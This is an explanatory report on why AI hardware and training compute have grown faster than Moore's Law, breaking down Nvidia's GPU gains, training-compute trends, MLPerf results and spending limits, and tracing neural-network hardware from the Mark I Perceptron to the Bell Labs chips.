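The same thousandfold gain can also be divided differently. The Next Platform's *A Peek Into The Future Of AI Inference At Nvidia* (2023), a report on a talk that Dally gave five months before his 2023 slides, attributes a factor of 4 to shorter numbers, because 8 bits are a quarter of 32, and a factor of 100 to architecture and instructions. Both versions multiply to 1,000. The total comes from published chip speeds, but the split between number formats and instructions is a matter of judgement.

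Part of the gain from shorter numbers came from the first halvings in length, which removed precision that most neural networks could do without. Dally explained in 2026 that Nvidia had designed the K20X's generation for graphics, which needed 32-bit numbers, and for scientific computing, which needed 64-bit ones. Researchers ran neural networks in FP32 because the chip offered nothing shorter.

### Instructions that do more work

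Before a processor can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules per instruction on a GPU, for a 45-nanometre process. In 2012 the largest arithmetic instruction on an Nvidia GPU was the fused multiply-add, which does one multiplication and one addition. In FP16 that arithmetic takes 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead uses 20 times as much energy as the calculation. Dally puts the overhead about 100 times higher on an ordinary CPU, which predicts upcoming instructions and discards the wrong predictions.

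Nvidia solved this by making each instruction do more. One new instruction multiplied four pairs of numbers and added up the results. In 2017, the V100 introduced HMMA (half-precision matrix multiply-accumulate), which multiplies two 4×4 matrices and adds the product to a third. Each of the 16 entries in the result needs four multiplications and four additions, so one instruction performs 128 operations. Dally recalled that Nvidia's marketing department disliked the engineers' name and called the circuits tensor cores.

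| Instruction | Multiply-accumulates | Arithmetic, picojoules | Overhead, picojoules | Total per multiply-accumulate, picojoules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fused multiply-add | 1 | 1.5 | 30 | 31.5 |
| Four-element dot product | 4 | 6 | 30 | 9 |
| HMMA | 64 | 110 | 30 | 2.2 |

On these figures, a multiply-accumulate takes about 14 times less energy with HMMA than with the original instruction, close to Dally's factor of 12.5.

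Dally's slides also give the overhead as a percentage: 2,000% for the fused multiply-add, 500% for the dot product, 22% for HMMA and 16% for IMMA, the 8-bit integer version. The first two are overhead divided by arithmetic energy. The same calculation would give 27% (30/110) for HMMA and 19% for IMMA, which uses 160 picojoules for arithmetic. Dally appears to have used a different method for these two, because 22% and 16% are much closer to the overhead's share of total energy. In 2026 he put the overhead on current GPUs at about 11%.

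The matrix instruction gives a GPU much of the advantage of a chip built only for neural networks. Such a chip saves energy mainly by eliminating general-purpose instructions, but a GPU has little of that energy left to save once one instruction covers 128 operations. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post on Nvidia's blog, Merritt quotes Dally as saying that GPUs can now be "as efficient as dedicated accelerators" while remaining programmable.

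### Skipping zeros

Many weights in a trained network are so close to zero that removing them hardly changes its answers. In 2015 Dally and Song Han published a method for removing most of a network's connections without losing accuracy. A chip could then, in principle, skip most of the multiplications, but the remaining weights are scattered irregularly, and Dally spent several years looking for hardware that could find them efficiently. One of his experimental chips, SCNN, multiplied all the non-zero inputs by all the non-zero weights and sorted out the results afterwards, which he now calls "almost exactly the wrong way" to do it.

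Nvidia succeeded with a fixed pattern, which it introduced with the A100 in 2020. In every group of four weights, at least two must be zero. Suppose a group contains the weights 0.9, 0.1, −0.05 and −0.7. The developer sets the two smallest to zero and then trains the network a little more, so that the other weights make up for the loss. The chip stores only 0.9 and −0.7, along with their positions, first and fourth. When it runs the network, it picks out the first and fourth inputs and does two multiplications instead of four. Every group takes the same amount of work, so the arithmetic units finish at the same time.

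This doubles the peak speed, but only if the developer has pruned the network to this pattern. Otherwise, the chip runs at half the advertised speed.

### Manufacturing and the second die

Dally credits manufacturing with a threefold gain in performance per watt between 2012 and 2024, as Nvidia moved from a process called 28 nanometres to one called 4 nanometres. The spacing between the metal wires, which he considers a more meaningful measure than the process names, shrank by slightly less than a factor of three. He told his Singapore audience that the numbers in the names, which would imply a sevenfold improvement, are "a little bit made up".

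The last factor in the 2026 breakdown is more silicon. The machines that print circuits can expose only a limited area at once, which caps the size of a die, a single piece of silicon. The B200 consists of two dies of the maximum size, joined by a link that carries 10 terabytes per second, so that software can treat them as one GPU. Nvidia had put two dies on one board before, in the K10, which was slightly faster than the K20X in FP32, but the K20X data sheet lists the K10 as two GPUs. Dally said of the B200 that "we kind of cheated a little bit", and when an audience member asked about future progress, he described the 5,000-fold gain as "really 2,500".

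### The K20X and the H100 by several yardsticks

The thousandfold claim compares the K20X with the H100 and can be checked against their data sheets. NVIDIA (2013) lists the K20X at 3.95 trillion FP32 operations per second. For the H100, NVIDIA lists 67 trillion in FP32, 1,979 trillion in FP16 and 3,958 trillion in FP8 or INT8. The FP16, FP8 and INT8 figures assume sparsity. Without it they halve, according to *H100*, Tübingen ML Cloud's page for users of a German research cluster. The H100 uses up to 700 watts. The K20X board uses 235 watts, according to NVIDIA's *Tesla K20X GPU Accelerator* (2013).

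| Yardstick | K20X | H100 | Gain | Gain per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 250 | 3,350 | 13 times | 4.5 times |
| FP32 on both chips, trillion operations per second | 3.95 | 67 | 17 times | 5.7 times |
| Trillion bit-operations per second | 126 | 15,832 | 125 times | 42 times |
| FP32 against FP16, without sparsity | 3.95 | 990 | 250 times | 84 times |
| FP32 against 8-bit, without sparsity | 3.95 | 1,979 | 500 times | 168 times |
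| FP32 against 8-bit, with sparsity (as advertised) | 3.95 | 3,958 | 1,000 times | 336 times |

The H100 falls well short of Moore's Law (32 times in ten years) on FP32 and exceeds it about fourfold in bit-operations. Per watt, its gain in bit-operations is only slightly above the Moore's Law rate. (Dally's 2022 slides put the K20X's generation at 300 watts, which would raise the last figure in the table from 336 to about 430.)

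The relevant row depends on the work. A scientist whose program needs full FP32 gets 17 times the peak speed, and someone training a network in FP16 gets 250 times. Only someone running a pruned network in 8-bit numbers gets the full thousandfold gain. A program limited by memory bandwidth, such as a language model generating text for a single user, gains much less than a thousandfold. The K20X can read about 62 billion 32-bit weights per second and the H100 about 3,350 billion 8-bit weights, or 54 times as many. A factor of four in that gain comes from using 8 bits per weight instead of 32.

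The peak figures also leave out gains from software. According to Dally's 2023 slides, new software alone made existing A100 systems up to 2.5 times as fast on industry training benchmarks.

In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT (2026) fitted trends to Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from the mid-2000s to 2025 and found a rate close to the one in bit-operations. Speed without sparsity doubled every 1.43 years in FP16, which gives about 127 times over ten years, and every 1.67 years in FP32. They object that Huang's law covers a narrow set of recent chips and mixes formats from FP16 down to FP4, which makes progress look nearly twice as large as in their own results. Their rates are faster than Epoch AI's 36% a year for 16-bit speed. They attribute the difference to counting tensor cores in the same series as the ordinary circuits,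 which makes the 2017 jump in speed part of the trend.

The FP32 row also shows that Dally's breakdown is incomplete. The ordinary FP32 circuits gained nothing from shorter numbers, matrix instructions or sparsity. If only the process factor had sped them up, they would be 2.5 times as fast, but they are 17 times as fast. Some of the difference comes from the threefold increase in power, which Dally doesn't list, and much of the rest comes from having more circuits. Transistor counts rise about elevenfold in ten years at the rate Epoch found for AI chips, a doubling every 2.9 years. The extra transistors also made room for the tensor cores.

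Using only the data sheets, the thousandfold gain divides as

17 × 7.4 × 4 × 2 ≈ 1,000,

where 17 is the growth in ordinary FP32 speed, 7.4 is the advantage of tensor cores in bit-operations, 4 is the cut from 32 bits to 8, and 2 is sparsity. Manufacturing plays a larger part on this reckoning, because the 17 depends heavily on additional transistors. This supports an objection that the journalist Joel Hruska raised in 2020, which The Chip Letter quotes: Huang's law cannot exist independently of Moore's Law. The Chip Letter accepts that it depends on Moore's Law in part, but argues from Dally's figures that there would have been dramatic progress anyway.

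### Which gains can happen again

The B200, the newest chip on Dally's chart, shows how the sources of growth have changed. Its peak performance is five times the H100's. Two dies account for a factor of two and 4-bit numbers for another two, which leaves 1.25 for everything else. The B200 therefore improved by about a quarter in bit-operations per die in two years, while Moore's Law gives a doubling over the same period.

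**Instructions** can contribute little more, because larger matrix instructions have already removed most of what was once an enormous energy overhead. If the overhead is now 11% of the energy, removing all of it would let the chip do about 12% more work for the same power.

Number formats have gone from 32 bits to 4, which is three halvings, and only two more remain before a number is a single bit. Dally expects future GPUs to use "quite a bit less than four bits". He says one bit is not a strict limit, because arithmetic coding gives frequent values such short codes that the average falls below one bit. That would save memory and bandwidth, but the chip would still have to decode the numbers before calculating with them. Dally says going from FP32 to FP16 was "really easy" and that whatever follows FP4 will be harder, though he still sees room for several doublings.

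Even getting down to 4 bits took considerable work. According to The Next Platform, Dally warned in 2023 that simply switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers makes accuracy "drop precipitously". A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the designer has to choose them carefully. Two techniques helped, and Nvidia now uses both in NVFP4, the B200's 4-bit format.

One improvement is better clipping. Suppose a layer's weights run from −0.8 to 0.8, but nearly all lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Spreading 16 values over the whole range leaves gaps of about 0.1 between them. If the designer instead treats every weight above 0.2 as 0.2 and every weight below −0.2 as −0.2, the gaps shrink to about 0.025. The few large weights become less accurate, but the rest become four times as precise, as though the format had two more bits. The best cut-off balances the clipping error in the large weights against the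 rounding error in the rest. Dally says that with optimal clipping, 4 bits are almost as good as 6.

The other technique is per-vector scaling. Designers used to choose one scale factor for an entire layer, so a few large weights could reduce the precision of all the rest. NVFP4 has a separate scale factor for every 16 numbers. Each factor takes 8 bits, or half a bit per number, which makes NVFP4 in effect a 4.5-bit format. Dally estimates per-vector scaling is worth roughly one more bit of precision.

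Both techniques were on Dally's list of future directions in 2023. They have since helped double speed in the move from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers, and another doubling would require refining them further. Two other items on the list, logarithmic numbers and more sparsity, are less developed.

A logarithmic format stores a number as a sign and a power of two, whose exponent can be fractional, such as 1/8 or 2/8. Multiplying two numbers then means adding their exponents, since 2^a × 2^b = 2^(a+b), and by Dally's figures an 8-bit addition takes about a seventh of the energy of an 8-bit multiplication. Adding numbers in this format is harder, because the chip has to convert them to ordinary form first. Nvidia proposes sorting the products into, for example, eight groups by the fractional part of the exponent and adding up each group separately. The chip then needs only eight multiplications to finish,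 even if it has summed 100,000 products.

Logarithmic numbers are also slightly more accurate. In Dally's 4-bit examples, the largest rounding error is 9% of the value, against 13% for floating-point numbers and 33% for integers. Dally was already recommending logarithmic numbers in 2022, but they have not caught on. He attributes this to floating-point numbers being almost as good and familiar to engineers. The possible gain is also limited, because arithmetic took only 47% of the energy in an experimental Nvidia accelerator, and moving and storing data took most of the rest. Even if arithmetic with logarithmic numbers used no energy, efficiency would not quite double.

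Sparsity could in theory give larger gains. A chip that could exploit networks with only a quarter of their weights left would do twice as much useful work as one limited to half, and with a tenth left, five times as much. It could also skip inputs that are zero, which the present pattern does not exploit. "We're not done with sparsity," Dally said in 2023, as Merritt reports in *Wide Horizons*. Dally was more cautious in his slides from the year before, which describe a real energy saving from sparsity as "surprisingly difficult" because the overhead of handling irregular data easily cancels the saving in arithmetic. Nvidia's products have so far gained only the factor of two available since 2020.

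Nvidia has tested some of these ideas together on a small experimental chip. It reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, using 4-bit numbers with per-vector scaling and inputs that were half zeros. The Next Platform compares this with about 10 trillion for the H100, although the H100's data sheet lists less than 6 trillion at full power, even with sparsity. The test chip covers only 0.153 square millimetres and was most efficient at its lowest voltage, where circuits are slow. A full-size GPU also uses energy for its main memory and its links to other chips, so its efficiency would be unlikely to improve as much.

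The Chip Letter proposes a weaker form of Huang's law, in which AI chips keep improving faster than Moore's Law but by a shrinking margin. Dally's estimate of the remaining gains is compatible with that. In his 2024 slides, he credits Nvidia's chips with a 1,250-fold gain in energy efficiency over twelve years, a doubling every 14 months. He estimates a further gain of about tenfold from better sparsity, number formats and data movement combined, but gives no date. At the old pace, a tenfold gain would take just under four years.

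## Why the total computing power used for AI grows faster than chips do

Even by Nvidia's own figures, the performance of a single AI chip doubles only about once a year. The doubling time most widely compared with Moore's Law, 3.4 months, is for training compute, the total number of operations used to train one model. A laboratory can raise that total by using faster chips, using more chips, or running them for longer.

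### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown by a factor of more than 300,000 since 2012. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's Law, would have given a factor of seven. The comparison runs from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

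OpenAI had to estimate most of these totals. AlexNet's developers reported training it for five to six days on two gaming GPUs, each with a peak of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s. OpenAI assumed that the chips ran at a third of their peak, which gives

2 × 1.58 trillion × 0.33 × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 5 × 10^17 operations.

As a check, OpenAI counted the multiplications and additions in the network and multiplied that count by the number of images processed, which gave 4.7 × 10^17 operations. For most systems, OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is good enough when the total grows 300,000-fold.

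OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them, though custom hardware also helped. Until 2014, most of the results it studied used one to eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016, the large ones used 10 to 100.

OpenAI later extended the data back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, though the older estimates are reliable only to within a factor of ten. Stanford University's AI Index repeated both rates in its 2019 report. Moore's Law concerns one chip at roughly constant cost, whereas a laboratory can double its training compute by buying twice as many chips, without any improvement in hardware. News reports often missed this difference and said that AI was advancing seven times faster than Moore's Law, a figure that comes from dividing 24 months by the later doubling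 time of 3.4 months.

The comparison also depends on the doubling time assumed for Moore's Law. According to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), OpenAI's article first used a doubling time of 18 months, which would have given a factor of 12 instead of seven.

The computing power used for the largest training runs did not keep doubling every 3.4 months. AlphaGo Zero, from late 2017, took about 1.5 × 10^23 operations to train, by OpenAI's figures. At that pace, the largest run of mid-2025 would have needed more than 10^31. As of 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of, for xAI's Grok 4, had taken about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly 50,000 times fewer than the 3.4-month pace implied.

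### Growth since 2020

Training compute has still grown far faster than any measure of chip speed. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020 (with a 90% interval of four to six), doubling every 5.2 months. The total increase over that period is about 10,000-fold, compared with about eightfold under Moore's Law.

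Sales of AI chips have grown more slowly. The combined computing power of AI chips sold in a quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Better chips account for part of the 2.5-fold growth. If performance per dollar rises 49% a year, buyers must also be spending about 1.7 times as much each year.

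Training compute can outgrow chip sales for a while if training runs get longer or the leading laboratories take a larger share of the world's chips. That share has room to grow. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025.

All these training figures are uncertain because the leading laboratories usually keep them secret. In December 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released some of its own. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. These counts include the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply there that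 Anthropic's largest models could still exceed 10^26, since the claim covers only "most" models. Roughly 29,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in 100 days at 40% of their 16-bit peak.

Correcting an error of this kind would lower the estimated growth rate without changing the overall picture. If outsiders' estimates were three times too high for the newest models but correct for those of 2020, the true growth over six years would be about 4.2 times a year instead of five.

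### Dividing the growth between chips, numbers and time

If chips run at a constant fraction of their peak, training compute is proportional to

speed of each chip × number of chips × length of the run.

Because these factors multiply, their percentage growth rates do not add up to the growth of the whole, but their logarithms do. The share that belongs to one factor is

share = ln(yearly growth of the factor) / ln(yearly growth of the total).

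Gains in computing power multiply, so each gain's share of the total is calculated with logarithms. If two tenfold gains produce a hundredfold gain, each accounts for ln 10 / ln 100, or half. Chip speed on a fixed number format grows 36% a year, so its share of fivefold annual growth is ln 1.36 / ln 5, or about 19%. The other 81% is a factor of 3.7 a year, which has to come from more chips, longer runs and the use of tensor cores or shorter numbers.

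Epoch AI made a similar calculation from the recorded details of large training runs since 2018:

| Factor | Growth per year (10th to 90th percentile) | Share of their combined growth |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 times (1.36–1.48) | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69 times (1.50–1.91) | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53 times (1.37–1.71) | 33% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because of rounding. The chips in these runs improved at exactly the rate of Moore's Law, and laboratories got the rest of the growth by using more chips and running them for longer. The three factors multiply to 3.6, somewhat less than the 4.2 that Epoch measured directly, because many developers disclose only some of the details. Starting the measurement in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in chip speed to 1.6 times a year.

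Dally attributes a much larger share of the growth to chips. In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture, he said that training compute grew 10 million times between AlexNet and a GPT model of about 2024. Nvidia's GPUs became 5,000 times as fast, and the remaining factor of 2,000 came from running many GPUs in parallel. On a logarithmic scale, chips account for ln 5,000 / ln 10,000,000, or 53%, of the growth.

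Dally's figure of 5,000 assumes a B200 running 4-bit numbers with sparsity. A model released in 2024 could hardly have used that setup, because the B200 and other Blackwell chips were only beginning to sell at the end of that year, and NVIDIA dates the first 4-bit training results in MLPerf to November 2025. Dally also doesn't account for the length of the training run.

A rough recalculation starts from AlexNet's two GPUs and ends with H100s using 16-bit numbers without sparsity. Each H100 is about 630 times as fast as one of AlexNet's GPUs. If the later run lasts 90 days instead of five and a half, that is another factor of 16, which leaves about 1,000 for the number of chips:

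630 × 16 × 1,000 ≈ 10 million.

So 2,000 H100s could do the job, and the chips' share falls to 40%. That is still above Epoch's 27% because the comparison includes the switch to 16-bit tensor cores, which mostly happened before Epoch's data begin.

### What MLPerf times measure

MLPerf Training is a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Participants train a given model to a required accuracy and report how long it took. MLCommons (2026) describes the benchmarks as tests of full systems, covering models, software and hardware. A shorter time can therefore come from better chips, but also from more chips, numbers stored in fewer bits or better programs. In the June 2026 round, 60% of the systems consisted of several linked computers, and participants used several ways of training in FP4, a 4-bit number format.

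MLCommons often compares the results with Moore's Law. In the June 2025 round, MLCommons (2025) reported that systems with eight processors had become 2.28 times as fast in six months at training Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and 2.10 times as fast at adapting a language model called Llama 2 70B. At the pace of Moore's Law, they would have become 1.19 times as fast. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) reports that performance on two generative AI benchmarks again improved faster than Moore's Law in the following round.

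The June 2025 comparison keeps the number of processors fixed, but its six-month period is misleading because that round was the first to include Nvidia's GB200 racks, so a whole chip generation's progress appeared between two sets of results. Over the two years between the H100 and the first Blackwell chips, a gain of 2.1 to 2.3 times is only slightly ahead of Moore's Law, and each Blackwell GPU contains two dies. MLCommons also found smaller gains on older benchmarks, which it took as a sign that the industry was prioritizing newer work.

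The gains are larger over longer periods. When version 3.0 of the benchmarks came out in 2023, VentureBeat quoted David Kanter, who directs MLCommons, as putting the gains since 2018 at 30 to 50 times. Moore's Law would give 5.7 times over those five years.

Nvidia has published enough results for one benchmark, training the language model Llama 3.1 405B, to separate some of the causes. Multiplying the number of GPUs by the training time in minutes gives the run's GPU-minutes, a measure that using more chips does not improve by itself.

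| Round | GPUs | Time, minutes | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 512 Hopper (the H100's generation) | 269 | 138,000 |
| June 2025 | 512 Blackwell | 121 | 62,000 |
| June 2025 | 2,496 Blackwell | about 27 | 67,000 |
| November 2025 | 2,560 Blackwell | 18.8 | 48,000 |
| November 2025 | 5,120 Blackwell | 10 | 51,000 |
| June 2026 | 8,192 Blackwell | 7.07 | 58,000 |

Training time falls by a factor of 38 from the first row to the last. Using 16 times as many GPUs accounts for about three-quarters of that drop on a logarithmic scale, and GPU-minutes fall only 2.4-fold. NVIDIA reports that changing the chip, with the number of GPUs fixed, gave a 2.2-fold gain.

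NVIDIA set a new record in November 2025 without a new generation of chips. Its fastest run was 2.7 times as fast as the best Blackwell run of the previous round and used more than twice as many GPUs. On a logarithmic scale, the additional GPUs account for 72% of the improvement. In NVIDIA's comparison of runs with about 2,500 GPUs, each GPU also did 42% more work, thanks to 4-bit training and better software.

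Adding chips brings diminishing returns because the chips spend more of their time exchanging results. The record run in June 2026 used 1.6 times as many GPUs as the one in November 2025 but was only 1.4 times as fast. Software can offset some of this loss. NVIDIA reports that in three months, new software alone made its GB300 GPUs 1.3 times as fast at training DeepSeek-V3, another language model. One of the changes let the GPUs complete an entire training step without waiting for instructions from the CPU.

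### Claims about whole racks

Nvidia has promoted the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, as 30 to 40 times as fast as the H100 at inference. The peak speed of one B200 is only five times that of an H100, so the remaining factor of six to eight would have to come from something other than the chip's peak speed.

Much of the rack's advantage can come from the links between its chips. It connects 72 GPUs at full speed, whereas a Hopper system connected eight. The advantage is largest when a language model is too large for eight GPUs or must generate text very quickly for each user, because a Hopper system must then pass data over a slower network or read more of the weights on each chip. Companies that run such models do benefit, but the advantage applies to a particular model, output speed and number format.

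The rack's lead is smaller in training. With equal numbers of GPUs, it was at first 2.2 times as fast as Hopper at training Llama 3.1 405B. NVIDIA later raised this to as much as 3.2 times, with the Blackwell chips using FP4 and the Hopper chips using FP8.

### Better algorithms and falling prices

AI also improves through algorithmic efficiency, when developers find ways to reach the same result with fewer operations, without new hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined many benchmarks into a single scale to compare models that had never been run on the same tests. It estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

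If training compute grows fivefold and each operation becomes six times as useful, the combined growth is 30-fold a year. Chip speed growing 36% a year would account for only 9% of it. But the multiplication is approximate. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. A laboratory can use such a method only because it has the extra compute, so the gain comes partly from the algorithm and partly from scale.

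Algorithms also explain most of the fall in the price of using AI. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. An earlier Epoch AI summary gave rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, which explains only about 16% of a 13-fold fall. The remaining factor of nearly nine comes mainly from smaller and better-trained models and from more efficient software for running them.

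### How long spending and power can keep rising

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training the largest models grows 3.5-fold each year. Training compute grows fivefold, so each dollar buys about 43% more compute every year (5 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 1.43), close to the Moore's Law rate. Increased spending accounts for 78% of the growth in compute. If spending kept growing at this pace for four years, the cost of a training run would rise from $500 million to $75 billion.

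The companies that build the data centres are already stretching their budgets. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. They would then have to draw on savings or raise money from lenders and investors. Training also competes for chips with the work of serving paying customers, and Epoch found that demand for generated text seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

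Electricity is another constraint. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of 3.3 times a year. Leading chips deliver about 40% more speed per watt each year, so the largest site's power supply would have to grow about 2.3 times a year to sustain that trend. A site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws about 1.1 gigawatts. After four years of such growth, the largest site would need more than 30 gigawatts, while all the AI chips in the world now draw only tens of gigawatts. Laboratories could spread a training run over several sites, but they would still need the electricity.

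Longer training runs help only temporarily. If their length grew by a factor of 1.53 a year, a 90-day run would become a two-year run within five years, and its chips and methods would be out of date by the time it finished.

Epoch nevertheless expects the present trends to continue through 2030. OpenAI was also right in 2018 that spending had plenty of room to grow, since the largest training runs then used hardware worth less than $10 million. But once budgets stop growing, training compute can grow only as fast as performance per dollar, which improves 49% a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes almost six years, compared with 17 months at today's pace.

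## Neural-network machines and chips built before 2000

Engineers have been building hardware for neural networks since the 1950s, although almost all the progress described so far came after 2012. They began with motors and electroplating baths and moved to silicon in the mid-1980s. By the early 1990s, several chips could run useful networks, some far faster than the workstations of the time.

### The Perceptron and Adaline

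On June 23, 1960, the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, showed the press the Mark I Perceptron, a machine that learned to sort pictures, according to SNAC's archive catalogue entry *Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, Inc. MARK I Perceptron press conference records, 1960*. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed it. Marvin Minsky, then a graduate student at Princeton, had started work on an earlier learning machine in 1951 with a few thousand dollars from the US Navy. But the Mark I is unusually well documented, because *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes every part of it.

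A modified camera held 400 light sensors in a 20 × 20 grid where the film would normally go. Each sensor that received enough light closed a relay, which sent a fixed voltage to some of the machine's 512 association units. The wiring between the sensors and the association units was effectively random and stayed the same during training. If an association unit's total input voltage exceeded a threshold, the unit switched on and sent a voltage between −11 and +11 volts to one of eight response units. A response unit switched on if its total input exceeded a threshold that could be as low as 0.005 volts.

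The voltage that an association unit sent was its weight. A small electric motor set this voltage by turning a potentiometer, the component behind the volume knob on an old radio. To train the machine, the operator showed it a picture and checked the response lights. If a light was wrong, the operator closed a switch that sent a voltage to the motors of the association units that had produced the error, and kept it closed until the answer changed. Even at full voltage, a motor turned its shaft only a sixteenth of a revolution per minute. To erase what the machine had learned, the operator ran the motors for about ten minutes, until they fell silent, and then for about ten more minutes in a second setting.

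Rosenblatt's group at Cornell later built Tobermory, a perceptron for sound named after the eavesdropping cat in a Saki story. It had 12,000 weights and used no motors. The Computer History Museum's *Tobermory Perceptron Analog Core Memory* explains that a magnetic core with about a hundred distinguishable states held each weight, or roughly six to seven bits.

At Stanford University, Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff took a different approach with Adaline, short for "adaptive linear element". As Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, describe it, an Adaline computes the weighted sum s of its inputs x_i, with weights w_i, and outputs +1 if s is positive and −1 if it is negative. To train it, the operator compares s with the desired answer d and changes every weight by

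change in w_i = α × (d − s) × x_i.

Suppose the inputs are +1 and −1, the weights are 0.2 and 0.4, and the correct output d is +1. The weighted sum s is −0.2, so the output is wrong, and d − s is 1.2. With α = 0.25, the first weight rises by 0.3 to 0.5 and the second falls by 0.3 to 0.1. Now s is 0.4 and the output is correct. This is the training rule used for today's networks, applied to a single neuron with the squared error as its loss.

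Widrow and Hoff invented a resistor for the weights, the memistor, whose resistance they could change by electroplating. Stanford University's *Publications of Bernard Widrow* dates his report on it to October 1960. Mind Matters (2026) describes the weights as thin pencil leads hanging in a plating solution. Current in one direction deposited metal on the lead, which lowered its resistance, and current in the other direction removed the metal.

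In the early 1960s Widrow's group built Madaline I, a machine with 1,000 memistors in which a layer of Adalines fed a fixed logic circuit, such as one that took a majority vote. Experiments on similar networks suggested that they could learn about two random patterns per weight, which would be about 2,000 for Madaline I. But the group failed to find a way to train several layers of adjustable weights and turned to adaptive filters, which use the same learning rule to clean up signals. Engineers at Bell Labs and elsewhere used the rule in high-speed modems and to cancel echoes on long-distance telephone lines.

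Neither the Perceptron nor Adaline did much real multiplication. Yann LeCun, who later worked on the Bell Labs chips, explains in *Deep Learning Hardware: Past, Present, and Future* (LeCun, 2019) that multiplying took too many resources at the time, whether in analog circuits, digital circuits or software. Designers therefore used neurons with only two output values. When an input is either 0 or 1, the machine only has to decide whether to add the weight to the sum. Interest in neural networks declined after Minsky and Seymour Papert published their critical book *Perceptrons* in 1969. For almost two decades, engineers built trainable hardware only for adaptive filters.

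### Multiply-accumulate with electric currents

Backpropagation, which can train networks with several layers, revived the field in the mid-1980s. It requires neurons whose outputs vary smoothly, so the next layer's inputs are no longer just 0 or 1 and the hardware has to multiply them by the weights. Many of the new chips did this with analog circuits, which represent a number by the size of a voltage or current.

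The current through a resistor equals the voltage across it times its conductance, the inverse of its resistance. If the voltage represents an input and the conductance represents a weight, the current is their product. When several resistors feed the same wire, their currents add up. Misra and Saha point out in their 2010 survey, *Artificial neural networks in hardware*, that a network of resistors can therefore act as a neural network's connections.

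Take inputs of 1, 2 and 3 volts and resistors that pass 5, 1 and 2 microamps per volt. The three currents are 5, 2 and 6 microamps, and the shared wire carries 13. That is the weighted sum

5 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 13,

and the circuit produces it as soon as the currents settle, however many inputs there are. A resistor cannot have a negative conductance, so designers used separate wires for positive and negative weights and subtracted one current from the other.

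A digital circuit needs dozens of transistors to multiply even short numbers and more to add up the results. An analog circuit can do the same work with a few components per weight and a shared wire. Misra and Saha list small area and high speed as the advantages of analog circuits, and limited accuracy as the disadvantage.

### The Bell Labs chips

In 1985 Bell Labs set up a department for adaptive systems in Holmdel, New Jersey, under Lawrence Jackel. LeCun joined it in 1988, and his 2019 account describes the chips the department produced over about a decade.

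| Chip | Neurons | Weights per neuron | Possible weights | Peak, billion connections per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistor array (1986) | 12 | 12 | fixed at manufacture | |
| 54-neuron chip | 54 | 54 | −1, 0, +1 | |
| Net32K | 256 | 128 | −1, 0, +1 | 320 |
| ANNA | 64 | 64 | 6-bit numbers | 4 |

(A connection is one multiply-accumulate, so these speeds would be twice as high in the operations per second that chipmakers quote today.)

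The resistor array packed 144 resistors into a square 6 micrometres across. It showed how small an analog weight could be, but its weights were fixed at manufacture. The amplifiers and converters around the array would also have taken up far more space than the resistors saved.

The 54-neuron chip had programmable weights. Each weight had only three possible values, so the circuit could add an input's current, subtract it or ignore it instead of multiplying. The chip could pick out simple features, such as edges, in black-and-white images, but it computed faster than data could get in and out.

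Net32K was named for its 32,768 weights. Users could combine its rows for greater precision. Four rows, with their outputs multiplied by 1, 2, 4 and 8, acted as a single row of 4-bit weights, which reduced the number of neurons from 256 to 64. A weight of 5, for example, needed a connection in the rows multiplied by 1 and 4.

Net32K also had shift registers, memories that move their contents one place at a time. As a convolution moves across an image, each patch of pixels overlaps the last one almost completely. If the patch is 16 pixels square, moving it one pixel to the right brings in 16 new pixels and keeps 240 old ones. The shift registers held the old ones, so the chip read only the new ones from external memory.

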